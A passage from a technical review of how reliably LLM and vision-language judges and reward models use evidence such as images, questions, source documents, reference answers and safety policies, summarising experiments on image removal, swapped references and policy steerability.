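Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, argue that comparing verdicts with and without the image does not distinguish a reaction to a missing image from a reaction to what the image contains. In their audit of nine judges, four proprietary models changed their verdicts 77% of the time when the image was blank, but 57% when it was the wrong image. Four open models showed the reverse pattern, changing their verdicts 24% of the time with a blank image and 41% with the wrong one.

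Their own test pairs a correct written solution to a question about an image with an equally fluent copy that contains one false claim about the image. A judge that ignored the image could not tell the two apart, so it would score the correct version higher at most half the time. The judges beat that rate in 27 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset. GPT-4o averaged 65%, and Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest model in the audit, averaged 87%.

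The researchers also edited the images so that the false claim became true, then checked whether the judge's verdict changed. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge changed its verdict for only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. One judge, Llama-3.2-Vision, caught every planted error in a set of 22 science questions but never changed its verdict to match an edited image. Someone who ran only the editing test would have concluded that this judge ignored images.

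The two studies are compatible because nothing in the text of Khanbayov and Kurban's equally detailed paired solutions favors either one, whereas in Zou and colleagues' pairs one answer usually looks better than the other. The results suggest that judges can use an image when the text gives them no reason to prefer an answer, but often fail to use it when the text favors one.

A verdict can also change because of an image the judge should ignore, so a change doesn't prove good judgment. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) had vision judges label text under guidelines to disregard an accompanying image. Irrelevant images made the labels less stable without providing any useful information.

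### Judges that know the answer and still choose wrongly

The park case suggested that a judge can read an image correctly and still rule against what it shows. Zou and colleagues give several more examples. In one, when Phi-4-Multimodal was asked to describe a photograph of a cat, it correctly said that the laptop under the cat was black. As a judge, it preferred an answer that called the laptop silver, and it praised that answer for its extra detail.

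Asked directly about a photograph of an open book, GPT-4o correctly read the heading at the top of the left page. But when it judged two answers to the same question, it said that this heading was on the right page, as the longer answer claimed. The longer answer seems to have changed how GPT-4o described the image, rather than leading it to accept an error it had detected.

Zou and colleagues say that such contradictions occur often but do not report a rate. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) report rates for two small judges in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They paired correct answers with copies containing a visual error and also asked each judge the underlying question directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of the pairs. In 14.0% of all pairs it also got the direct question wrong, and in 16.4% it answered that question correctly but still failed to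 prefer the correct answer. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, these last two figures were 9.4% and 14.1%.

More than half of the errors therefore came from judges that had answered the direct question correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Both judges have only about 7 billion parameters, so the proportion could differ in larger models.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, avoid the problem of misleading pairs being harder by keeping the image, question and answer the same and changing only whether an explanation accompanies the answer. Without an explanation, 14 judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones. With a plain explanation, they rejected 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of correct ones. Explanations written to be persuasive had about the same effect as plain ones.

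The judges had become more willing to accept any answer, while their average ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones barely changed. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so most of the damage did not show up in that figure. The image still mattered, because replacing it with a blank made judges worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type.

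Cai and colleagues also included easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. When wrong answers to these questions came with persuasive explanations, the judges rejected 77% of them, down from 84%. The drop was larger on the main set (12.5 points), which suggests that explanations have more influence when the judge is unsure what the image shows.

### Results on newer judges

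Zou and colleagues tested judges from 2025 or earlier. Cai and colleagues tested several from 2026, with mixed results. With a plain explanation, GPT-5.4's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 35.4% to 27.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%. On a second dataset, however, explanations also made GPT-5.6 Luna too ready to accept wrong answers.

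In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models, including the leading ones from late 2025, grade single answers on a 10-point scale. They replaced each image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture and measured how much the score fell as a fraction of the largest possible fall. A drop from 9 to 5 gets a value of 0.5, because the score could have fallen by 8 points. A judge that checks the image should have a value close to 1.

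| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

At GPT-5.1's rate, an answer that earned 9 points with its image would still earn about 7.5 with a black rectangle in its place. Gemini-3-Pro would give it less than 2. The three models were among the strongest of their time, so general ability does not predict the result. Extended reasoning usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5's value for black images from 0.54 to 0.68.

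A judge might assume the image had failed to load and therefore grade the text charitably, especially if it was required to give a number. So Lee, Park and Im let three judges decline to score. GPT-5 mini declined in 17% of cases. When it did score, it deducted even less for missing material than before, an average of 0.15 instead of 0.22. But the 0.15 average excludes the cases it declined, and declining is a sensible response to a black image.

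An unrelated image is also an easy mismatch to spot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.91 when the image was unrelated. But in Khanbayov and Kurban's test, where the error was a single detail, it scored the correct solution above the flawed one only 50% of the time, with ties counted against it. When choosing among several candidate answers about charts, it picked a visually wrong one only 11% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight judges in that experiment.

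In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted small errors in good answers to 600 questions about images, such as calling a dalmatian a labrador. People checked that each error deserved a lower score. With a basic prompt to grade one answer at a time, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the flawed answer the same score as the original in 32% of cases. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 did so in more than 40%.

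Even these figures may overstate how many errors the judges detected, because the researchers counted any change in score as a detection, and some of those changes were probably noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score after 68% of the planted errors, but also after 57% of harmless edits such as paraphrases. The difference was smaller for the other three judges.

Pairwise grading worked better. When the judges saw the original and the flawed answer side by side, they failed to choose the original in 13% to 23% of cases. They also usually declared a winner when the two answers were equally good.

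Khan and colleagues did not remove the image, so many of the misses could be due to poor perception. The same uncertainty applies to *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of assistance for visually impaired people, where GPT-5.4 scored 52.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.9% on answers with one planted error. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), replacing the image with a description of the scene's underlying state raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.469 to 0.765, so poor perception seems to cause a good part of the errors.

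Vision judges also miss some errors that they could catch without looking at the image. In another of Khan and colleagues' conditions, the judge received the original answer as a reference. The flawed answer differed from it only in the planted error, so comparing the two texts would have revealed the error. The judges still gave the flawed answer full marks in 15% to 22% of cases.

### Reward models that learn to do without the image

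Outsiders cannot easily inspect the general training that gives a judge its preference for detail, but researchers can examine the preference data a reward model learned from. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three sets of paired answers about images, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter vision model.

The models averaged 91.4% when each was tested on new pairs from its own dataset. Removing the images at test time lowered that average by only 2.8 points. Models trained and tested without images scored within 1.2 points of those that had them. The text of the answers was therefore nearly enough to predict which answer the annotators or dataset designers had preferred.

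These text patterns did not carry over to other data. When Li and colleagues tested each model on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell to 68.1%. The model trained on the POVID dataset scored 100% on its own test pairs but only 47.8% on one of the others, which is worse than guessing.

POVID's designers made the bad answers by inserting false details into good ones. Many of those details had nothing to do with the question, so a model could learn to reject irrelevant description without using the image. The preferred answer was longer in only 31.5% of POVID's pairs, compared with 67.8% in RLHF-V, another of the datasets. A reward model trained on POVID could therefore learn the opposite of the bias that Zou and colleagues found. In both cases the model relies on the text, and the training data determines the direction of its preference.

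Answer length explains little of the text-only models' accuracy, which fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter.

To see whether the full models relied on the same shortcuts, the researchers split the unfamiliar test pairs by whether a text-only model got them right. On average, the full models were 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right. As with informativeness bias, the pairs that model got wrong may simply be harder.

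Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing the training procedure. They gave more weight to training pairs on which the text-only model failed, since the image is most likely to matter there. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. The vision model and datasets were unchanged, so much of the original weakness came from what training had rewarded, not from an inability to use images.

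## Removing the question or the source from a text grader

Researchers have also tested text graders by removing the user's question or the source document. The results seem to conflict. Reward models for mathematics pick solutions almost as well without the question, but judges that check claims against a document do little better than guessing when the document is removed.

### Mathematics without the question

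In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied open reward models that score worked solutions to mathematics problems. They changed one part of the input at a time and measured how much the score changed. In the truncation tests, they deleted the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. In the shuffling test, they paired solutions with the wrong questions. In the number-change test, they kept a question's wording but replaced its numbers with random ones.

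Deleting the question generally changed scores less than deleting parts of the solution. It also changed them less than shuffling the questions did. Changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

The researchers then measured the effect on best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks. The first two columns use solutions from a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the third uses solutions from a weak 1-billion-parameter general model.

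| Input to the reward model | Strong solver, 1.5B reward model, N = 16 | Strong solver, 7B reward model, N = 16 | Weak solver, 8B reward model, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 |

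Removing the question lowered the smallest reward model's accuracy from 66.5% to 66.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than claimed.

Their other tests show that the models do not ignore the question. Replacing it with another problem's question removed most or all of the benefit of selection in two of the three columns, which would not happen if the models gave a solution the same score whatever the question said. Scores also changed when the numbers in the question changed. A careful grader should change its score in this case, because a correct solution usually becomes wrong. But Xu and colleagues report only how much the scores changed, not in which direction, so we cannot tell whether they fell when they should have.

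Removing the question may barely reduce a grader's accuracy, because a full solution often reveals what the question was. Suppose a solution begins, "Maria buys 12 pens at $3 each, so she pays $36." A grader can check the multiplication without seeing the problem. It would miss only errors such as a misreading, where the problem said Maria bought 15 pens. If 19 of every 20 wrong solutions contain a slip in the working and one misreads the question, a grader that is perfect with the question would miss only that one without it.

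Selection with the strong solver and the smallest reward model also added only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose by removing the question. On MATH500, one of the four benchmarks, that reward model did slightly better without the question (86.0% against 85.4%, or three of 500 problems), so some of these differences are probably noise.

Selection had more room to help the weak solver. It added 10.4 points when the grader saw the question and 7.4 when it didn't, and removing the question did as much damage as removing half the solution. One possible reason is that a weak solver misreads more questions, but Xu and colleagues did not sort the errors by type.

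### The part of a reward that depends only on the answer

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, try to measure how much of a reward comes from the answer alone. They write the reward for answer y to prompt x as a sum:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here r₂ is the prompt-free reward, which stays the same whatever the prompt, and r₁ is the prompt-related reward. A reward model's preference between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores, so they split the gap in the same way:

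Δr(x) = Δr₁(x) + Δr₂

Many splits would satisfy this equation. Mao and colleagues choose the Δr₂ that leaves the prompt-related part with no overall preference between the two answers:

average over prompts of σ( Δr(x) − Δr₂ ) = ½

The function σ, from the reward model's training loss, turns a gap into a probability of preferring the first answer. The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce these two answers. The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range.

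For example, suppose two prompts have equal weight, and the first answer leads by 3 points under one and by 1 point under the other. Then Δr₂ is 2, because σ(1) and σ(−1) average ½. These 2 points of the lead don't depend on the prompt, while the first prompt adds 1 point and the second subtracts 1.

Mao and colleagues took a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model and replaced the prompts in its training data with randomly chosen ones. The gaps between the scores of different answers stayed centered on their original values, so much of the model's preference did not depend on the prompt.

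Some of this stability may be legitimate, since a clear answer can be better than a garbled one under almost any prompt. A stable gap between two answers' scores can also hide a reaction to the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the gap cancels any change that affects both answers equally. If an irrelevant prompt lowered both scores by 5 points, the reward model would have detected the mismatch, but the gap would not change.

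Modrzejewski and Radzikowski looked at individual scores instead. They replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Answers written for the same original prompt still tended to receive similar scores, presumably because the answers carry traces of that prompt. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and how highly people had rated its answers fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Part of the drop may have occurred because the fixed instruction is an unusual prompt for such answers.

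The decomposition works poorly for answers that reveal their prompts. Hardly any other question could have produced a full solution to a given mathematics problem, so nearly all the weight in the average falls on that question. Δr₂ then equals the whole gap, and the formula counts the entire preference as prompt-free, even if the reward model compared every line with the question. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the two quantities are close when an answer fits only a narrow range of prompts, and that a simple sum may not suit every reward model.

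Their training experiments provide stronger evidence of neglect. They trained a small reward model on a dataset built so that the preferred answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs. The prompt-free gap quickly grew in favor of the longer answer, even in pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. When the researchers postponed training on pairs with a large prompt-free gap, the model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

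In another dataset, the better answer depended on the prompt. The researchers copied half of their original pairs, added an instruction such as "Give a response that is as short as possible", and reversed the preference to match. A model that used the prompts could have learned both sets of preferences. Under ordinary training, adding these pairs lowered the RewardBench score from 52.0% to 46.4%, while the modified training kept it at 51.6%.

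In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, then used its error as an extra signal in training a reward model. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder scored the original answer above a stylistic rewrite up to 87.7% of the time, but it could not distinguish the answers people preferred from those they rejected. Both kinds probably address the prompt, so measuring relevance cannot replace judging quality.

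### Judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues ran their main comparison of blind and informed judges on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims from 11 datasets. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but price made little difference to accuracy without the document.

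The researchers also used RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers in which people marked the errors. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of marked text that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Without the source, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.217. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model, scored 0.336 with the source.

The earlier example of the house with a second floor comes from RAGTruth, and it shows why a better model may not help. The assistant had replied that the passages did not allow it to estimate the cost. Imagine two versions of the case:

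- In one, the passages never mention cost, and the reply is correct.
- In the other, a passage gives a price range, and the reply is wrong.

A blind judge receives the same text in both versions, so it has no basis for treating them differently. Approving the reply is wrong in the second version and rejecting it is wrong in the first, so the judge's balanced accuracy on such pairs is 50%, however capable it is.

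Most claims are not this extreme, and a blind judge can sometimes use general knowledge to spot a false one. Kumar and colleagues therefore call their three blind judges' similar scores a plateau, not a limit on what any blind judge could achieve.

Checking an answer for consistency did not make up for the missing source either. When the researchers gave a blind judge a tool for finding contradictions within an answer, the judge raised fewer false alarms, but the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. An answer can be internally consistent and still contradict its source, whereas in mathematics many errors are visible in the working.

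The informed judge might have benefited just from having more text, so Kumar and colleagues also gave it a wrong source of similar length, taken from another item. On answers without errors, the judge made an average of 12.4 false complaints with no source, 20.9 with the wrong one and 7.5 with the right one, so the content of the source mattered.

The figures for errors found are less reliable, because a small language model matched complaints to marked errors. With this matching, the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, the shares were 95% without the source and 92% with it. The LLM-AggreFact and F1 results do not depend on this matching.

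Seeing the source did not always help the judge much. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on AI-written dialogue, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. For translations from English into German and Russian, the judge found fewer errors when it could see the English.

On a set of short factual questions, a judge without the source was more accurate when it didn't see the question either. Its balanced accuracy was 0.790 when it saw only the answer and 0.645 when it also saw the question. It flagged 20% of correct answers without the question and 54% with it. Kumar and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and then treat other answers as wrong. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole difference.

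All three researchers work at a company called Hosho. They wrote down their predictions before the runs but kept them in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the timing. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction and 32 met the bar they had set. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from theory failed, but the main contrasts between blind and informed judges held.

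### Why a small loss is ambiguous

Removing the document lowered the balanced accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' judges on LLM-AggreFact by about 20 points, whereas the image reliance scores of Zou and colleagues' vision judges never exceeded 4 points. The tasks also differed, so these results don't establish that judges use documents but ignore images. The LLM-AggreFact judges had to determine whether a document supported one claim, whose wording offered few clues. The vision judges had to choose the better of two answers, one of which usually looked better.

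A small loss can have at least three causes, and each predicts a different result in a follow-up test.

| Cause | Example | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect: the grader does not use the evidence | A judge picks the more detailed answer whatever the image shows | Edit the evidence so that the other verdict becomes correct; the verdict stays the same |
| Redundancy: the remaining input repeats the evidence | A mathematics solution restates its question | Make the evidence conflict with the artifact; the verdict changes |
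| A benchmark solvable without the evidence | The wording of an answer gives away its label | Train a simple model on the remaining input; it beats guessing |

These causes can occur together. If a benchmark rewards a shortcut, for example, a grader may learn to neglect the evidence.

Researchers found the same problem years earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models that never saw the premise. On several of the ten datasets they tested, these models clearly beat always guessing the most common label.

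Benchmarks for graders can also be partly solvable without the question. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can find faulty steps in medical reasoning. The paper also trains a simple classifier on word statistics from single steps, without the question or neighboring steps. Given one faulty and one correct step from a carefully matched set, the classifier would rank them correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

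A model that could succeed without the evidence may still use it when it is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that hypothesis-only models had solved and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input could still use the new context, even though the hypothesis pointed strongly to the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reached a more mixed conclusion, that full-input models may still rely on part of the input alone, depending on the task and the data.

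A large drop in accuracy when an input is removed can also mislead. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) includes a premise about a boy smiling at a camera and the hypothesis that the boy is crying. A model given only the hypothesis got the label wrong. A model also given the premise's last noun, "camera", got it right, because similar training examples with that word were contradictions. Removing the premise would lower the second model's accuracy, even though the model used only one word of it and not the fact that the boy was smiling. Similarly, a judge that only looked for words shared by a claim and its document would do worse without the document.

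### What a sound removal test must control

Researchers can find items on which the evidence decides the verdict by running a grader without the evidence and keeping the items, or matched pairs of items, on which it does no better than chance. They can also classify errors by where the proof lies, as Kumar and colleagues did for 49 categories of error before scoring their judges. Supplying the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points where the proof was entirely outside the answer, and lowered it by 10 points where the proof was entirely within it. An average over all the errors would have hidden this difference.

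The rest of the input must not reveal what the researchers removed. For mathematics, a better test would use solutions that misread the question but contain no other mistake. A grader would need the question to reject these solutions, so a small loss on them when the question is removed would be much stronger evidence that the grader ignores it than the 0.4-point loss in Xu and colleagues' test.

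A grader may react to the deletion itself as well as to the loss of the evidence, as Khanbayov and Kurban argued for images. Replacing the evidence instead of deleting it helps to separate the two effects. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's procedure compares the original prompt with random prompts, prompts of similar length, prompts on similar topics and paraphrases. A paraphrase should not change the verdict, so it shows how much scores move when the meaning stays the same. The instructions around the evidence should also stay the same, but they changed in Kumar and colleagues' test of removing the question.

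Replacing the evidence still cannot show that the grader uses the content of the evidence, because the grader may detect only that the new text is off topic. To test that, researchers have to edit a relevant detail so that the correct verdict changes, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with the context.

Overall accuracy hides gains and losses that cancel out, so researchers should also count the verdicts that change when the question or source is removed, and report errors on sound and defective work separately. For reward models, they need the individual scores as well as the gaps between them.

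A small loss from removing the evidence means little unless the grader had room to do better with it. In the mathematics tests with a strong solver, selection could add little. On summaries of long documents, by contrast, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.700 even with the document, so the blind judge had not already found everything the document could reveal. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not use a source that long.

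## Giving the grader evidence that contradicts its beliefs

To test whether graders overrule evidence, researchers have contradicted their beliefs in two ways, with false reference answers and with altered safety policies.

### The swapped-reference experiment

In the study with the Lando Norris example, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write two candidate answers per question, one to match the original reference and one to match its false replacement. For a question about what Iceland is made of, the original reference is "volcanoes" and a false replacement is "glaciers". A judge can then grade four pairings of answer and reference.

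| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict | Verdict from the judge's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Volcanoes | Correct | Correct |
| Volcanoes | Glaciers | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Volcanoes | Incorrect | Correct |
| Glaciers | Glaciers | Correct | Incorrect |

The researchers summarize a judge's results as an accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

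Each accuracy is an average over two pairings. A judge that only compares the candidate with the reference has a gap of 0, while one that uses only its own (correct) knowledge has a gap of 100 points.

The two main kinds of swap were random and plausible. A random swap replaced the reference answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, so the reference for the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup might be Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. Lee and colleagues kept a plausible swap only if none of their 13 judges accepted it as true.

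The judges graded answers from four question sets. The largest drops came from random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives percentages for six of the judges. The last two columns split the swapped-reference accuracy into its two pairings.

| Judge | Original references | Swapped references | Matches with the swapped reference accepted | Original answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
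| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

(For the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, the two pairings average 84.5%, slightly below the overall figure that Lee and colleagues report.)

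GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B scored about 50% with swapped references because they rejected most answers, both those that matched the reference and those that were true, as if an answer had to meet both conditions. The small Qwen reasoning model accepted most answers that met either condition. Qwen-2.5-72B scored well below 50%, which neither rule can produce. It must have given the wrong verdict on both answers to at least 29% of the questions, as a judge would if it ignored the reference and graded from its own knowledge.

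All three rules give perfect scores when the references are true. A developer who validated these judges on an ordinary benchmark would therefore see accuracies above 90% but could not tell from them which rule each judge was following.

### When judges accept correction

Lee and colleagues tested whether strange references had simply confused the judges. They found questions that a judge answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. The accuracy gap nearly vanished, so the judges could grade against a false reference when it matched their own answer.

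The same result shows that judges do not always side with their own beliefs. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer. A judge that always followed its own answer would have done much worse with the original references, making the gap strongly negative. The gap was close to zero, so the judges must have accepted the original references about as readily as their own answers. They had got these questions wrong, so their beliefs were probably weak.

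In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that judges can be corrected. They had models grade answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer itself, its agreement with human graders was 0.21 without a reference answer, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose only to 0.24 with a reference that GPT-4o had written, but to 0.67 with a correct one from a human expert.

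Other results from Lee and colleagues also suggest that the strength of the belief matters. The gap was larger for questions whose answers never change than for those whose answers change quickly, and it was larger when the swapped reference named a famous person. One such reference named Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man. A judge probably has enough information about Johnson to rule this out, but it may have none about an obscure actor.

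False references also produced a larger gap when they were implausible. On SciQ, GPT-4o's gap was 48.7 points with random swaps and 22.0 points with plausible ones.

### Do more capable judges do better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability "does not vanish with increased evaluator capacity". Their results support this if capacity means the number of parameters. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gap with random swaps was 23.7 points for Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion.

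Their results do not support the claim for capability in general. On the same questions, the gap was 37.3 points for GPT-4o, 27.2 for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for GPT-5. Across all four question sets and both kinds of swap, GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' statement that all the judges show substantial drops.

Training a model to reason before it answers seems to help, at least in larger models. On SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. For Qwen-3-4B, the gap was only slightly smaller with reasoning (40.0 points, compared with 44.3), and the type of error changed. The ordinary version rejected most answers that matched a swapped reference, while the reasoning version accepted most original answers that contradicted one.

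GPT-5's result may not carry over to harder tasks. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) asked six models to answer questions from a passage and ignore what they already knew. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop in accuracy, scoring about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with them.

GPT-5.2 also made the reverse mistake of relying on the passage when told to ignore it and answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its beliefs, 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted them, and 71.8% with an implausible one. The passage's plausibility therefore affected the answers even though it should have been irrelevant.

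Sun and colleagues suggest that the bias in judges may grow as models become stronger. But they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and answering a question from a passage is harder than checking whether a sentence matches a short reference. On the matching task, the evidence from GPT-5 suggests that the bias may shrink as models become stronger.

### Prompts that did not solve the problem

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. In the first, they told the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it must grade only by the reference. In the second, they added worked examples in which the reference was false. In the third, they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and in the fourth, they took a majority vote over several such runs. The table gives the accuracy gap in points, averaged over the four question sets.

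| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Instruction to ignore outside knowledge | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with majority vote | 41.1 | 5.7 |

The explicit instruction reduced the gap for random swaps by about a third and barely changed it for plausible ones. Worked examples had little effect. Step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the gap for plausible swaps but increased it from 48.7 to 66.2 points for random swaps on SciQ.

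To understand the increase, the researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to dispute the reference. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, then failed the candidate for repeating it. The researchers read only cases where reasoning had caused an error, so the 50 cases do not show how common this pattern is overall.

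Majority voting could not help much with random swaps because the error was systematic. If a judge rejects the same matching answer on most runs, the vote will reject it too.

GPT-5 had average gaps of 2.0 points for random swaps and 0.7 for plausible ones with the standard prompt. Switching to GPT-5 therefore worked much better than any change to GPT-4o's prompt. Lee and colleagues did not test the modified prompts on other models. They suggest training judges on examples where the reference contradicts the model's beliefs.

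### Safety judges with new information and new policies

A reference answer can be false, but a safety policy is a decision about what to allow. If a company's policy prohibits any mention of alcohol, a request for wine recommendations violates it, whatever the judge learned in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges on requests that they had to classify as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They measured two properties:

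- **Context-sensitivity** is the share of verdicts that change when the judge receives extra information about the request.
- **Steerability** is the share of verdicts that change when the judge receives a different policy.

Alloula and colleagues measured context-sensitivity with 194 requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024, near many of the judges' training cutoffs. One was a question about why people online were writing "learn Chinese". The added context was that sports fans say this to underperforming players to suggest they will end up playing in China.

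Explanations like this raised the judges' average F1 score by about 0.06. Irrelevant explanations had little effect on accuracy. On a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations of regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew the terms. The judges also changed their verdicts more often on requests that contained rare words. As in the swapped-reference study, the new information had more influence where prior knowledge was weak.

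A high context-sensitivity score may partly reflect instability, because the judges that changed their verdicts most often after relevant explanations also tended to change them after irrelevant ones.

The steerability tests used two altered policies. One declared every mention of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other declared any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even neutral information. Following these policies on the multilingual requests would have required changing more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed an average of 5%. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the original one, which suggests that they were mostly applying standards learned in training.

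The judges could follow an unfamiliar policy if it had nothing to do with those standards. When Alloula and colleagues declared all mentions of ball sports unsafe and everything else safe, most judges classified texts about sports and other topics with more than 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the judges applied the sports policy to the multilingual requests, many of which were harmful but none of which mentioned sports. Most judges called them all safe, as the policy required. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, called 15% to 45% of them unsafe, a mistake that many developers would prefer a safety judge to make.

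#### Neutral labels

Alloula and colleagues also removed all references to safety and asked the judges to sort requests into categories "1" and "2". This more than doubled steerability on the multilingual requests. They conclude that the association with safety, not a failure to understand the policy, had kept the verdicts from changing.

Steerability counts every changed verdict, right or wrong, so a higher score does not always mean better verdicts. The researchers also report balanced accuracy for ten combinations of altered policy and test set, and neutral labels improved it in eight. The largest improvement was from 57.5% to 68.1%, on the multilingual requests under the first altered policy. But when the judges graded models' replies to those requests under the second policy, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

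The prompt with neutral labels also specified what belonged in each category for each topic, while the original prompt stated a general rule and then described the topics. The clearer layout may explain some of the improvement.

#### Policies that only change the threshold

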